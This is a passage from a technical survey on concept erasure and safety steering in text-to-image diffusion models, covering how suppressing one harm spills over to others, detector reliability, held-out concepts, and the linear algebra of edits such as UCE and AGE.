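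Dropping NudeNet doesn't fully solve the problem, because Q16 flags many kinds of harm without identifying which one is present. According to Xue and colleagues, Q16 converts an image into a CLIP vector, compares it with a fixed set of stored vectors, and flags the image unless the closest one is the "safe" vector. Xiang and colleagues used only Q16 on violence prompts in their steering tests, so their violence figures could still include some nudity.

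Pooling can also hide spillover. If an image shows both a wound and a naked body, and an edit removes only the wound, the detectors still flag the image and the table shows no change.

### Prompts with more than one label

Some I2P prompts have several category labels, and Xue and colleagues count each of these prompts under all of its labels. Training against nudity can therefore lower the violence rate if it makes images from prompts labeled both sexual and violent harmless, even if it has no effect on purely violent prompts.

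A short calculation shows how much overlap this would take. Let $q$ be the share of violence prompts that also carry the sexual label. Suppose training produces a relative drop $D$ on every prompt with the sexual label and no change on the others. If both kinds of violence prompt start at the same flagged rate, the violence rate falls by $qD$, and the transfer ratio is

$$\frac{qD}{D}=q$$

The apparent transfer ratio is then the share of a category's prompts that are also labeled sexual. The mildest ESD edit had a ratio of 0.26 for violence, so overlap alone could explain it if 26 percent of the violence prompts were also labeled sexual. For harassment, where the ratio was 0.98, nearly every prompt would need both labels.

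At most 38 percent of the prompts in I2P can belong to more than one category. Schramowski and colleagues built the dataset from 26 keyword searches, which returned at most 6,500 results containing 4,703 distinct prompts. A prompt can gain a second category only if another search also found it, so at most 1,797 prompts can have more than one. The true share is probably much lower, because many duplicates would come from several images made with the same prompt, or from two keywords in the same category. The overlap between two particular categories could still be well above or below the average.

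Researchers can avoid the problem by leaving out every violence prompt that also carries the sexual label. They can recalculate the results from the existing images.

### Unrelated images counted as safe

A harm detector will pass a blurred image or an empty landscape. Kil and colleagues use a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to assign four labels that can identify such cases. They designed the labels to test their own method, Example-Based Spatial Guidance (EBSG), but they are useful for judging any method.

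Each harm has its own label definitions. For nudity, "safe" means a fully covered person, "partial" includes swimwear and lingerie, and "full" means explicit nudity. The fourth label, "not relevant", means the image contains no person. For violence, "not relevant" means the image has no people, weapons, conflict or injuries. This label is assigned without considering the prompt, so it catches only the most extreme failures. For example, an image of a calm man in a field counts as relevant even if the prompt described a battle.

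Kil and colleagues also ran the older detectors on the same images. The table compares the results in percent. It uses Q16 for 60 I2P self-harm prompts and NudeNet for the 79 nudity prompts in the Ring-A-Bell attack set. All the methods ran on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and targeted the harm being tested.

| Test and method | Flagged by detector | Full | Not relevant | Safe or partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
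| Self-harm, original model | 82 | 55 | 2 | 43 |
| Self-harm, SLD (strongest) | 13 | 8 | 87 | 5 |
| Self-harm, SAFREE | 22 | 62 | 2 | 37 |
| Self-harm, EBSG | 55 | 28 | 13 | 58 |
| Nudity, original model | 63 | 51 | 4 | 46 |
| Nudity, ESD | 35 | 14 | 8 | 78 |
| Nudity, RECE | 9 | 0 | 46 | 54 |
| Nudity, EBSG | 11 | 3 | 1 | 96 |

The strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) had the best Q16 score of any method on self-harm, but 87 percent of its images contained nothing related to the subject. Only 5 percent were safe or partly violating, the worst result of any method. On nudity, RECE ranks well ahead of ESD when scored with NudeNet but behind it when scored with the four labels, because nearly half of RECE's images had no person in them.

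The same problem occurs with violence prompts, on a smaller scale. The strongest SLD setting reduced full violations from 62 to 5 percent, but irrelevant images rose from 2 to 27 percent. Up to 25 points of the 57-point drop could therefore come from images that no longer show the prompt's subject. Xiang and colleagues probably used this setting when they found that steering away from sexual content halved the flagged rate for violence, so part of that apparent spillover could have the same cause.

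Even without a safeguard, Stable Diffusion 3 produced irrelevant images for 33 percent of the illegal-activity prompts, perhaps because many I2P prompts never name the harm. The increase over the original model is therefore more informative than the raw share. In a separate test of EBSG, Kil and colleagues inspected every image labeled irrelevant and found coherent pictures that departed from the requested scene.

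#### How far to trust the four labels

Kil and colleagues designed both EBSG and the labels by which it scores best, so a check against human judgment matters. They asked 20 people to label 400 images and kept the 328 that had at least three votes. Qwen3-VL chose the same label as the majority for 62 percent of them, or 83 percent if "safe" and "partial" count as one label. With those two labels combined, agreement ranged from 70 percent for harassment to 93 percent for sexual content, with violence at 90 percent.

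The "not relevant" label was the most reliable. People agreed with all 79 of the labeling model's "not relevant" labels, and the model missed only 4 other images that belonged in that group. However, the images came from the original model, SAFREE and EBSG, so the study didn't test the label on the SLD and RECE images, where it mattered most.

The "full" label was much less reliable. The model gave it to 32 of the 34 images that people considered full violations, but also to 53 others. Its counts of remaining harm are therefore probably too high.

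### Harms that the detectors miss

Detectors can also overlook harm. Lei and colleagues compared Q16 and NudeNet, used together, with human judgments of 1,000 images. Of these, 700 covered the seven I2P categories, and 300 covered less common subjects such as propaganda, political content and the misuse of protected characters or brands. They report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that people also call harmful) with recall (the share of harmful images that the detector flags):

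$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

A perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | I2P categories | Less common subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Q16 and NudeNet | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The standard detectors do fairly well on the categories in most spillover studies and poorly outside them. Lei and colleagues blame the detectors' fixed vocabularies. If they're right, the detectors' errors are mostly missed harms, but the F1 scores can't confirm this because they combine misses with false alarms. The vision-language model did better on both sets. But Lei and colleagues also pooled its answers, counting an image as harmful if the model found any of ten harms, so their test doesn't show whether it can tell violence from nudity.

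On FLUX.1 Dev, Q16 and NudeNet flagged 33 percent of images from hate-speech prompts but only 3 percent from prompts about legal opinions. Xue and colleagues warn that such low figures may reflect gaps in the detectors rather than a safe model. The 3 percent figure could also be accurate, since it's hard to see how a picture could give harmful legal advice.

#### What missed harm does to a spillover figure

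Missed images don't necessarily distort the relative drop. Let $h$ be the true share of harmful images, $r$ the detector's recall, and $f$ the share of harmless images that it flags by mistake. The flagged rate is

$$rh+f(1-h)$$

If there are no false alarms, $f$ is zero and $r$ cancels out of the relative drop. A detector that misses half of all violent images would still give the correct relative drop, as long as it misses the same share before and after training. A constant false-alarm rate, however, makes the drop look smaller. With a recall of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, a true fall from 40 to 20 percent appears as a fall from 42 to 26, a relative drop of 38 percent instead of 50.

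The larger danger is that training changes how the remaining harm looks, so the detector misses more of it. SAFREE's self-harm result in the table above may be an example. Q16 flagged 82 percent of the original model's images and 22 percent of SAFREE's, which suggests that SAFREE worked well. But Qwen3-VL rated slightly more images as full violations with SAFREE (62 percent) than without it (55 percent). Kil and colleagues caution that such a disagreement doesn't show which program is right, and Qwen3-VL's tendency to overuse the "full" label makes this case hard to settle.

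The choice of detector can also greatly change the relative drop. Lei and colleagues retrained AlignGuard on their own dataset, Sage, which includes propaganda along with six of the I2P categories. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the flagged rate on Sage prompts, measured with Q16 and NudeNet, fell from 50.5 percent before training to 43.0 percent after, a drop of 15 percent. Measured with Qwen3-VL, it fell from 78.5 to 42.1 percent, a drop of 46 percent. Relative drops are therefore comparable between studies only if the studies use similar detectors.

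### A measurement that would settle it

A better test would run a separate detector for each harm on every image. For a model trained against nudity, this would give two tables, one for the original model and one for the trained model, with prompt categories as rows and detected harms as columns. Comparing the tables would show, for example, if images from violence prompts contained less nudity after training but no less violence.

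Park and colleagues have come closest to this. For 379 I2P prompts, many of which could involve more than one harm, they asked Qwen3-VL whether each of seven harms was present in the image, including by implication. A second model, Gemma 3, gave similar results. But their safeguard, CALM, covers all seven categories, so the test didn't measure what happens to an untargeted harm. The same questions would work just as well on images from a model trained against nudity alone.

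The test would also need to check that the requested scene is still there. Ring-A-Bell makes this easier because it has a harmless counterpart for each harmful prompt, and Park and colleagues used CLIP to measure how well the images matched the intended text. A weight-editing method called UCE cut the attack success rate from 80 to 11 percent, but its images had the lowest match of any method tested, 0.240 compared with 0.273 for the original model. A vision-language model could check for specific details, such as whether the image for a prompt about a stabbing in a train station shows a station and two people.

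Researchers would need to compare each detector with human judgments, especially for harassment, where Qwen3-VL and people agreed least. They could then take the violence prompts that have no sexual label and measure the share of images that keep the requested scene but contain no violence. If training against nudity raised that share, the suppression would have spilled over to violence.

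## Harmful concepts left out of a trained category

A developer who trains an image generator to avoid violence can't list every violent thing that users might ask for. The training data might include stabbings and riots but leave out the guillotine, making it a held-out concept. Whether the model still draws a guillotine then depends on how much the suppression spills over from the trained concepts to held-out ones in the same category.

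In the most direct test, Lei and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the suppression carried over to harmful concepts outside the training data, although the training covered other concepts in the same categories. Suppression seems to spread much less when the name of a broad class is erased. In an experiment with everyday objects, models trained to avoid the word "vehicle" still drew cars.

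### A test with 21 held-out concepts

Lei and colleagues propose Personalized Safety Alignment (PSA), a form of preference tuning that takes a description of the user as a second input. Its training dataset, Sage, contains 44,100 preference pairs covering 810 harmful concepts. For each concept, a language model writes harmful prompts, then makes a safe version of each by replacing the harmful object or action and keeping the background and style. The two prompts in a pair should therefore be more alike than in AlignGuard's data, where safe prompts had to be "very positive".

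Which image counts as better depends on the user. Lei and colleagues simulated 1,000 users, each with an age, a religion, health conditions and a list of banned categories. For a violent prompt, the safe image counts as better if the user bans violence, and the violent image does if the user allows it. For a safe prompt, the safe image always counts as better.

The original model stays frozen. PSA adds a second cross-attention step beside the one that reads the prompt, and sums the two results:

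$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K_{\text{text}},V_{\text{text}})+\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K_{\text{user}},V_{\text{user}})$$

Both steps use the same query $Q$ from the image. Training changes only the matrices that compute $K_{\text{user}}$ and $V_{\text{user}}$ from a vector describing the user.

Lei and colleagues tested PSA on 21 concepts that they had kept out of the training list, three in each of the seven trained categories. The concepts include a guillotine execution (violence), a swarm of aggressive paparazzi (harassment), decomposing roadkill (shocking content) and the wall of ice that some flat-earth believers imagine around the world (propaganda). The researchers ran PSA with its strictest profile, a simulated five-year-old who bans all seven categories. For comparison, they also tested AlignGuard, retrained on Sage. They used Qwen3-VL to flag the harmful images from all the models.

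These are the flagged rates on SDXL. The last column divides the relative drop on held-out concepts by the drop on trained ones, as the transfer ratio does for whole categories.

| Model | Trained concepts | Held-out concepts | Drop, trained | Drop, held-out | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SDXL | 84.2% | 85.5% | – | – | – |
| AlignGuard | 48.5% | 62.1% | 42% | 27% | 0.65 |
| PSA, strictest profile | 12.4% | 35.2% | 85% | 59% | 0.69 |

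The original model's rates for trained and held-out concepts are almost equal, so the held-out concepts were not unusually easy or hard for it to draw. PSA had a larger gap between the two than AlignGuard (23 percentage points compared with 14) but protected better on both. A method that suppressed nothing would have almost no gap, so the gap alone is a poor measure of how well suppression spreads. By the ratio, the two methods spread suppression about equally well.

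However, the sample has only 21 concepts. If each concept were either always or never flagged, a rate of 35 percent would mean about 7 were flagged, with a standard error of about 10 points. PSA's 27-point lead over AlignGuard on the held-out concepts is probably real, but the difference between ratios of 0.65 and 0.69 is too small to distinguish from noise.

AlignGuard also seems to have trained poorly in this study. On CoProV2 prompts, Q16 and NudeNet flagged 48 percent of the original SDXL's images and 45 percent of the retrained AlignGuard's. Liu and colleagues reported that their own version lowered the rate from 49 to 9 percent. The test therefore doesn't show how well the original AlignGuard handles held-out concepts.

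#### How new the concepts were

The 21 concepts were absent from training but belonged to trained categories, so the results don't show what would happen with a category that nobody had thought of. Some of the concepts may also have been closely related to training concepts, as guillotines are to beheadings, which would have made them easier to suppress.

Lei and colleagues suggest that PSA learned general visual features of unsafe images, such as the texture of gore or patterns of nudity. That could explain the guillotine, but not the wall of ice, which contains neither gore nor nudity. Separate results for each category would help test this explanation, because a large drop for propaganda would need a different one, but the researchers report only the overall rate.

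Some drops in this test are not clear gains. For example, the held-out "shocking" concepts include harlequin ichthyosis, a severe genetic skin disease. A parent might want the model to avoid it, but a medical teacher would want the model to be able to depict it.

### Suppression for a user who allows the content

PSA also suppressed a lot of content that it was supposed to allow. One test profile describes a 35-year-old man who bans only non-consensual content. With this profile, Qwen3-VL flagged 33 percent of SDXL's images for the trained concepts, down from 84 percent. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the choice of profile made little difference. The rate fell from 78.5 percent to 29.5 percent with the same profile and to 24.2 percent with the strictest one.

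When a user allows a category, the training pairs favor the harmful image for a harmful prompt, so the suppression probably came from the pairs for stricter users or from the safe prompts, for which the pairs always favored the safe image. Lei and colleagues present the permissive profile mainly as a way to get better-looking images, and on SDXL it scored higher than the original model for visual appeal. But a user who wanted to illustrate a war would still have lost many of the images.

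A general pull toward safe images could have caused the 61 percent drop in allowed content. If so, it could also explain much of the 59 percent drop on the 21 held-out concepts, even if the model had learned nothing that connects a guillotine with other violence. Running those concepts with the permissive profile would help separate this general pull from generalization based on the banned categories. If the flagged rate fell almost as far as it did with the strictest profile, most of the apparent generalization would have little to do with those categories.

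### Erasing a class by its name

Concept erasure often starts from a single word, so a developer might hope that erasing "violence" would remove everything violent. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested whether erasing a class of harmless objects by name also removes its members. They grouped 79 everyday objects into 11 classes, such as vehicles, animals and food. They erased each class from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six methods, including ESD, RECE and AdvUnlearn, and then prompted the edited models for members of the class.

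After the researchers erased a category, the models could mostly still generate its members. With "vehicle" erased, a classifier still recognized a vehicle in 92 to 95 percent of the images for prompts such as "car" or "red car", depending on the method, compared with 96 percent for the original model. For food, the rate went from 94 percent to between 88 and 94. In seven of the 11 classes, the class still appeared in more than 80 percent of images after all six methods. (The paper's text gives the number as six in one place and eight in another, but its table supports seven.) Kitchen items fell the most, from 95 percent to between 59 and 66.

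Averaged over the 11 classes, the rate fell from 92 percent to between 81 and 84, a relative drop of at most 11 percent. The edits worked on the class names themselves, at least in the sample images. All six methods stopped the model from drawing food when the prompt just asked for food, but "a large pizza" still produced a pizza.

Erasure spread much more when the prompt kept the erased word. Saha and colleagues also tested prompts that added a size, color or material to the erased concept, such as "small red car" after erasing "car". The rate on these prompts fell from 93 percent to between 23 and 34 percent, a relative drop of 63 to 75 percent. The edits therefore seem to depend heavily on the erased word, which is missing when "vehicle" is erased and the prompt says "car".

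Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, found a similar weakness without using classes. They tested five erasure methods on 206 concepts, including the seven I2P harm categories, with prompts that describe a concept without naming it. For example, a model that no longer responds to the word "dog" may still draw one when the prompt mentions a loyal companion with a wagging tail. Most of the methods did noticeably worse on these prompts than on prompts that name the concept.

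#### From the members up to the class

Suppression may spread more easily in the other direction, from many members of a class to the class itself. Saha and colleagues erased 63 variants of a couch, such as "red couch" and "large couch", and checked whether the model still drew couches. It still did after a single edit erased all 63, but erasing them one after another worked much better. Similarly, in AlignGuard, seven experts trained separately and then merged did better than one LoRA trained on everything.

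Erasing many members of a class can make a model worse at drawing the class itself. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, show sample images in which Stable Diffusion gets worse at drawing a "person" as the number of erased celebrities grows. They treat this as damage and design their method to prevent it by restricting the edit to directions that don't represent the parent class.

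For a harm category, a developer would want the opposite. Erasing enough specific kinds of violence might suppress violence in general. This could be one reason PSA, which learned from hundreds of concepts, suppressed held-out concepts much more than erasing a class name suppressed its members. The comparison can't prove this because the two experiments also differ in other ways, including the base model, the type of training, and whether the concepts were harms or household objects.

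### What the word "violence" leaves out

"Violence" is probably a worse label than "vehicle" because violent scenes can have very little in common visually, as Chen and colleagues' negative-prompt tests indicated. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with bloodshed, gunfights and riots. In the paper's samples, SAFREE and a weight-editing method called TRCE suppress the bloodshed but miss much of the rest.

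Cai and colleagues' alternative describes each harm with 16 prototypes instead of one word. They write 400 prompts for a harm and a near-identical version of each without it. Stable Diffusion 1.4 makes four images from every prompt, and CLIP converts the images to vectors. The researchers subtract the harmless vectors from the harmful ones, and a clustering algorithm sorts the differences into 16 groups. The center of each group becomes a prototype, and the researchers then search for a text input that points in the same direction. If a user's prompt is close enough to a prototype, the program steers the image away from the closest one.

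Using prototypes for all seven I2P categories cut the share of images that Q16 flagged from 35.6 to 5.2 percent overall and from 40.1 to 5.8 percent for violence. SAFREE's rates were 8.8 percent overall and 9.6 percent for violence. The advantage over one-word methods is less clear, because ESD's violence rate in the same comparison was almost as low, at 6.3 percent. However, Cai and colleagues took that number from another paper, and other studies found ESD much weaker on violence.

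In a better test of wider coverage, Cai and colleagues varied only the number of prototypes, from 1 to 128, for sexual and shocking content. As the number rose to 16, detectors flagged fewer images, but the images matched their prompts less well. With 32 or more, the match improved again and the suppression remained strong. They didn't repeat this test for violence, the example that motivated the method.

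Wider coverage also takes in harmless concepts. To interpret the prototypes, Cai and colleagues looked up the words closest to each one. The prototypes for violence lie near "riots" and "gore", but also near "stadiums", "cheerleader" and "bartender". Several prototypes for illegal activity lie near "graffiti" and "mural". The program might therefore steer a picture of a rugby match away from its subject.

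Prototypes improve coverage by including more kinds of violence, so the results don't measure spillover to a kind left out. To measure that, the researchers could remove every prompt about riots from the 400, rebuild the prototypes, and count how often the model still draws riots.

Developers can also add training data for each harm they want to cover. To extend their method from sexual content to violence and hate, Yousaf and colleagues added 8,931 pairs of prompts from the violence and illegal-activity categories. The average flagged rate on I2P was then 1.4 percent. They don't report the rate without the extra pairs, which would have shown how much spillover from sexual content alone could suppress the other harms.

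### Searching for other wordings

Even a narrow concept can be worded in more ways than anyone can list. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trains on the target in many contexts, such as a celebrity waving or shaking hands, instead of on its name alone. For celebrities, this improved the paper's measure of erasure by about 50 percent.

The method in Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, which has no connection to the Sage dataset, looks for the missing wordings automatically. Zhu and colleagues distinguish erasing a word from erasing a "concept domain", meaning all the inputs that lead the model to draw the concept. Their program starts from a short prompt containing the target word and adjusts the vectors of the surrounding words. Let $a$ be the original text encoder's vector for the starting prompt. For an adjusted prompt $p$, let $f_{\text{old}}(p)$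 and $f_{\text{new}}(p)$ be its vectors from the original encoder and the one in training. The search minimizes

$$-H_1+\frac{H_2}{H_1},\qquad H_1=\cos\bigl(a,f_{\text{new}}(p)\bigr),\quad H_2=\cos\bigl(a,f_{\text{old}}(p)\bigr)$$

A high $H_1$ means the partly trained encoder still maps the prompt close to the original concept, so the erasure has missed the prompt. A low $H_2$ means the prompt has moved far from the starting wording. After 30 steps of this search, the program applies ESD's training target to the prompt it found, then searches again.

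Zhu and colleagues compared several versions for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet found in images for the I2P prompts, the number of successful attacks out of 142 Ring-A-Bell prompts, and two scores on everyday captions, FID (lower is better) and CLIP score (higher is better).

| Training | Body parts | Attacks | FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
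| None (original model) | 303 | – | 16.6 | 31.1 |
| ESD, the word "nudity" | 34 | 58 | 18.2 | 30.2 |
| Search using only $H_1$ | 19 | 10 | 19.8 | 28.6 |
| Full search | 6 | 4 | 19.2 | 29.5 |
| Full search, other concepts unprotected | 2 | 0 | 66.4 | 15.3 |

Most of the improvement over ESD on the attack prompts came from the search itself, though some may have come from training the text encoder, which ESD leaves unchanged. Adding $H_2$, which pushes the search away from the starting wording, further reduced successful attacks from 10 to 4 and exposed body parts from 19 to 6.

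Zhu and colleagues report large reductions in other harms too. Across all seven I2P categories, Q16 flagged 30.3 percent of images from the original model, 18.2 percent from ESD and 2.6 percent from SAGE. For violence, the rates were 30.0, 20.4 and 2.0 percent. Zhu and colleagues don't specify which words they erased for this test, so it's impossible to tell how much of the drop is spillover. The original model's rates are also oddly uniform, between 28 and 33 percent in every category, whereas Cai and colleagues found rates from 19 to 55 percent with the same detector.

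The last row of the table shows the result of covering a whole domain without protecting other concepts. The model produced almost no nudity, but its pictures no longer matched ordinary captions. The full method prevents this by also training the encoder to keep its original behavior on 243 everyday objects. These objects come from COCO, which also supplies the captions for the FID and CLIP scores, so the scores may overstate how well the edit preserved other subjects.

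## Why an edit to one concept moves its neighbors

Editing one concept moves others because the model uses the same matrices for every prompt. For one family of erasure methods, we can calculate how far each concept moves. The distance depends on how similar the concept's text vector is to the target's, not on whether the concept is harmful. An edit that weakens a held-out kind of violence will therefore move a harmless concept just as far if it is equally similar to the target.

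### A formula for the side effect

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduces UCE, a method that edits a model with a formula instead of training. UCE changes the matrices that compute keys and values in the cross-attention layers so that the target's name produces the same output as a replacement. The replacement might be "art" for an artist's name, and it is an empty prompt for "nudity".

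Let $W_0$ be one of the original matrices, $c$ the target's text vector and $c^*$ the replacement's. In the simplest version, the new matrix $W$ minimizes

$$\lVert Wc-W_0c^*\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W-W_0\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the target's output toward the replacement's, and the second penalizes changes to the matrix. An earlier method called TIME uses this version, and UCE generalizes it.

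Write $\Delta=W-W_0$ for the edit and $r=W_0c^*-W_0c$ for the intended shift, which would turn the target's output fully into the replacement's. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\lambda\Delta=(r-\Delta c)\,c^\top$$

Multiplying both sides by $c$ and solving for $\Delta c$ shows how far the target moves:

$$\Delta c=\frac{|c|^2}{\lambda+|c|^2}\,r$$

Substituting this back gives the edit itself, and applying the edit to any other text vector $n$ gives the side effect:

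$$\Delta=\frac{r\,c^\top}{\lambda+|c|^2},\qquad \Delta n=\frac{c\cdot n}{\lambda+|c|^2}\,r$$

All concepts shift along the same line $r$, but by different distances. If the vectors have length 1, $c\cdot n$ is the cosine of the angle between them. With $\lambda=0.25$, the target moves $1/1.25 = 0.80$ of the intended shift. A neighbor with a cosine of 0.6 moves 0.48 of it, and an unrelated concept with a cosine of 0.1 moves 0.08 of it.

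A larger penalty doesn't make the edit more selective. With $\lambda=1$, the target would move 0.50 and the neighbor 0.30, so the neighbor would still move 60 percent as far as the target.

### Adding a protected list

UCE reduces the side effect with a list of concepts to protect. For each protected vector $p$, it adds the term $\lVert Wp-W_0p\rVert^2$, which penalizes any change in that concept's output. The shift of any vector $n$ becomes

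$$\Delta n=\bigl(c^\top N^{-1}n\bigr)\,r,\qquad N=cc^\top+\sum_p pp^\top+\lambda I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Suppose a developer protects one neighbor, A, with $\lambda$ still at 0.25. The table gives the resulting shifts as fractions of $r$, for invented cosines.

| Concept | Cosine with target | Cosine with A | Shift, no list | Shift, A protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
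| Neighbor A | 0.6 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Neighbor B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Neighbor C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated concept | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Protecting A preserves it well and weakens the erasure only slightly. It also helps preserve B, which resembles A. But C moves slightly further than it did without the protection, because the edit now relies more on the parts of the target's vector that A doesn't share, and C shares some of those parts.

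A long list of protected concepts can cover most of the directions that a group of concepts shares. Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase 10 artists while protecting different numbers of others, then checked the effect on 100 artists who were in neither group. They needed to protect at least 500 artists to leave those 100 almost unchanged.

Small shifts can also add up. If ten unrelated targets each have a cosine of 0.1 with some other concept, and all ten edits push in the same direction, that concept moves 0.80 in total. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports severe cumulative damage from using UCE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to replace celebrities with "person" while protecting 100 others. A face detector recognized the protected celebrities in 90 percent of the original model's images, but in 71 percent after 10 erasures, 32 percent after 50 and 21 percent after 100.

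### What the linear picture leaves out

The rest of the network turns the shifted output into a picture, which may stay recognizable until the shift passes some threshold. A shift of 0.48 therefore doesn't mean that 48 percent of the images fail. Such a threshold may explain why models still drew cars after researchers erased the word "vehicle".

The formula also treats keys and values alike, although a small change in a key can redirect attention to a different word. When Li and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with their own method, editing both the key and value matrices changed four other painters' styles more than editing only the value matrix did. The average FID between images from before and after the edit was 42 when both matrices were edited and 29 when only the value matrix was.

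The formula only partly describes fine-tuning. ESD-x trains the same cross-attention matrices that UCE edits. In plain gradient descent, each training step changes a matrix by an error signal multiplied by the input vector, so a neighbor shifts in proportion to its similarity to the target. But the error signal varies with the image and the noise level, and common optimizers rescale each entry of the update.

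ESD-u edits layers whose inputs are image features, so its spillover depends on the similarity between partly formed images. Two prompts with dissimilar wording could produce similar features. Methods that retrain the text encoder change the text vectors themselves, and so the cosine similarities between them. In all these cases, similar concepts should still degrade most, but measuring how much requires an experiment.

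### Mapping the damage between 25 concepts

In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) measured the damage directly. Their test set, NetFive, contains 25 object classes in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings, and electronic or office equipment. Each group has a central concept and four related ones. To find concepts related to "English springer", they generated 500 pictures of that dog and recorded which other classes were among an image classifier's top ten guesses for each picture. "Clumber spaniel" was in the top ten for 315 pictures and "Border collie" for 39.

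They then erased one concept at a time, using an empty prompt as the replacement. For each of the 25 concepts they generated 500 images and recorded how often the concept was among the classifier's top five guesses. If $G_0(j)$ is this rate for concept $j$ in the original model and $G_e(j)$ the rate after erasing concept $e$, the damage is

$$\Delta(e,j)=G_0(j)-G_e(j)$$

Bui and colleagues represent these numbers as a graph in which each point is a concept and the strength of each link is how much editing one concept damages the other.

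Erasing a concept strongly affected mostly similar concepts. Erasing "English springer" reduced its rate to zero and sharply lowered the rates for the other four dogs, while most vehicles, instruments, buildings and devices kept nearly their original rates. The linear formula predicts this pattern because only vectors similar to the erased concept's move far.

"Bell cote" (a small housing for bells on a roof) and "oboe" were exceptions to this pattern, because their recognition rates fell whichever concept the researchers erased. The original model already generated them poorly, with rates of roughly 60 percent, compared with nearly 100 percent for most of the other concepts. When only the classifier's top guess counted, every erasure lowered the rate for "oboe" by more than 30 percentage points.

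This could be a threshold effect. A change that pushes a barely recognizable oboe out of the classifier's top five guesses may leave a well-drawn ambulance among them. If so, the well-drawn concepts also shifted, but the top-five measure didn't detect it. Bui and colleagues do find weak effects on distant concepts when they measure the classifier's confidence instead.

Erasing one concept could also damage a second more than erasing the second damaged the first. For vectors of equal length, the formula gives the same fractional shift in both directions, because $c\cdot n$ equals $n\cdot c$. The difference must come from something else, such as the size of the intended shift or how easily each concept becomes unrecognizable.

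Bui and colleagues repeated the test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different text encoder and different training data. Again the damage was mostly local and "bell cote" was fragile, but "projector" was fragile instead of "oboe". This difference suggests that a concept's fragility depends on how well the particular model has learned it.

They also erased "nudity" and "gun" and found little effect on the 25 concepts, except for the two fragile ones. NetFive contains no swimmers, statues or other close neighbors of nudity, so this result doesn't show that erasing nudity leaves harmless pictures unaffected.

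### Choosing the replacement

The replacement affects the damage because it sets the length of $r$. Suppose $W_0$ roughly preserves distances and all vectors have length 1. A replacement with a cosine of 0.6 to the target is then 0.89 away from it, and one with a cosine of 0.1 is 1.34 away. Choosing the closer one makes every concept's shift a third smaller, including the target's, so a replacement that is too close would barely erase the target.

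*SuMa* (2025) uses the same reasoning to find replacements for narrow concepts such as the robot R2-D2. It trains a new word vector on pictures of the target and uses early versions as replacements, when the vector still represents something more general. For R2-D2, the early vector was 0.64 from the target, while the word "robot" was 1.23 away. Mapping the target to a nearer vector requires a smaller change to the weights.

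Bui and colleagues tested seven replacements for one concept in each NetFive group: a synonym, two closely related concepts, a broader category, two unrelated concepts and an empty prompt.

- The synonym caused the least damage but also erased the target least effectively.
- The unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt.
- The broader category, such as "dog" for "English springer", still damaged related concepts and sometimes weakened the erasure.
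- A close relative preserved the other concepts best while still erasing the target. Examples were "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer" and "moving van" for "garbage truck".

The empty prompt that UCE uses for nudity is therefore probably a poor choice for protecting neighbors.

#### An automatic search

Since nobody wants to pick a relative by hand for every target, Bui and colleagues built the choice into training. Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), searches for a replacement $t$ while it trains the edited model $\theta'$ to erase concept $e$:

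$$\min_{\theta'}\max_t\Bigl[\lVert\epsilon_{\theta'}(e)-\epsilon_\theta(t)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\epsilon_{\theta'}(t)-\epsilon_\theta(t)\rVert^2\Bigr]$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the original model's noise prediction, and $\lambda$ now balances the two terms. The search maximizes both. A high first term means the replacement differs from what the edited model currently generates for the target, which rules out synonyms. A high second term means the edit is disturbing the replacement, which is usually a sign that it is a close neighbor. Training then minimizes the same two terms, so that the target's prompt produces the replacement and the replacement stays intact.

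The program alternates one search step with one training step. The search covers the 100 vocabulary entries closest to the target and can blend a few of them. For nudity, it selected concepts such as "model", "drawing" and "toy".

Erasure depends heavily on the search vocabulary, because the search can't avoid near-synonyms if the vocabulary contains little else. When Bui and colleagues had ChatGPT list concepts resembling each target, the search for "church" selected "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine", and the model kept drawing churches. Across the five targets in that test, the erased object was absent from the classifier's top five guesses for only 42 percent of images. With a vocabulary of ImageNet classes, the figure was 93 percent.

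With the ImageNet vocabulary, Bui and colleagues erased five objects at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested whether it could still generate five others. The others were recognizable in 96 percent of images with AGE, compared with 56 percent with ESD and 50 percent with UCE. The gain was smaller on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the figures were 83 percent for AGE and 75 percent for ESD.

AGE's advantage over UCE nearly disappeared when Zhang, Cheng and colleagues erased one object at a time and used a stricter top-one measure in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026). Accuracy on the other objects fell by 5.6 percentage points with AGE and 6.7 with UCE. One possible reason is that damage accumulates over multiple edits, so a better replacement has little to prevent when there is only one.

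### Exact protection with null-space methods

UCE treats protection as a penalty that it weighs against erasure. As Li and colleagues point out, this compromise leaves some shift in the protected concepts, at least when they overlap with the target. Null-space methods instead forbid any edit that changes a protected vector's output. If the columns of $C$ are the protected vectors, the edit must satisfy

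$$\Delta C=0$$

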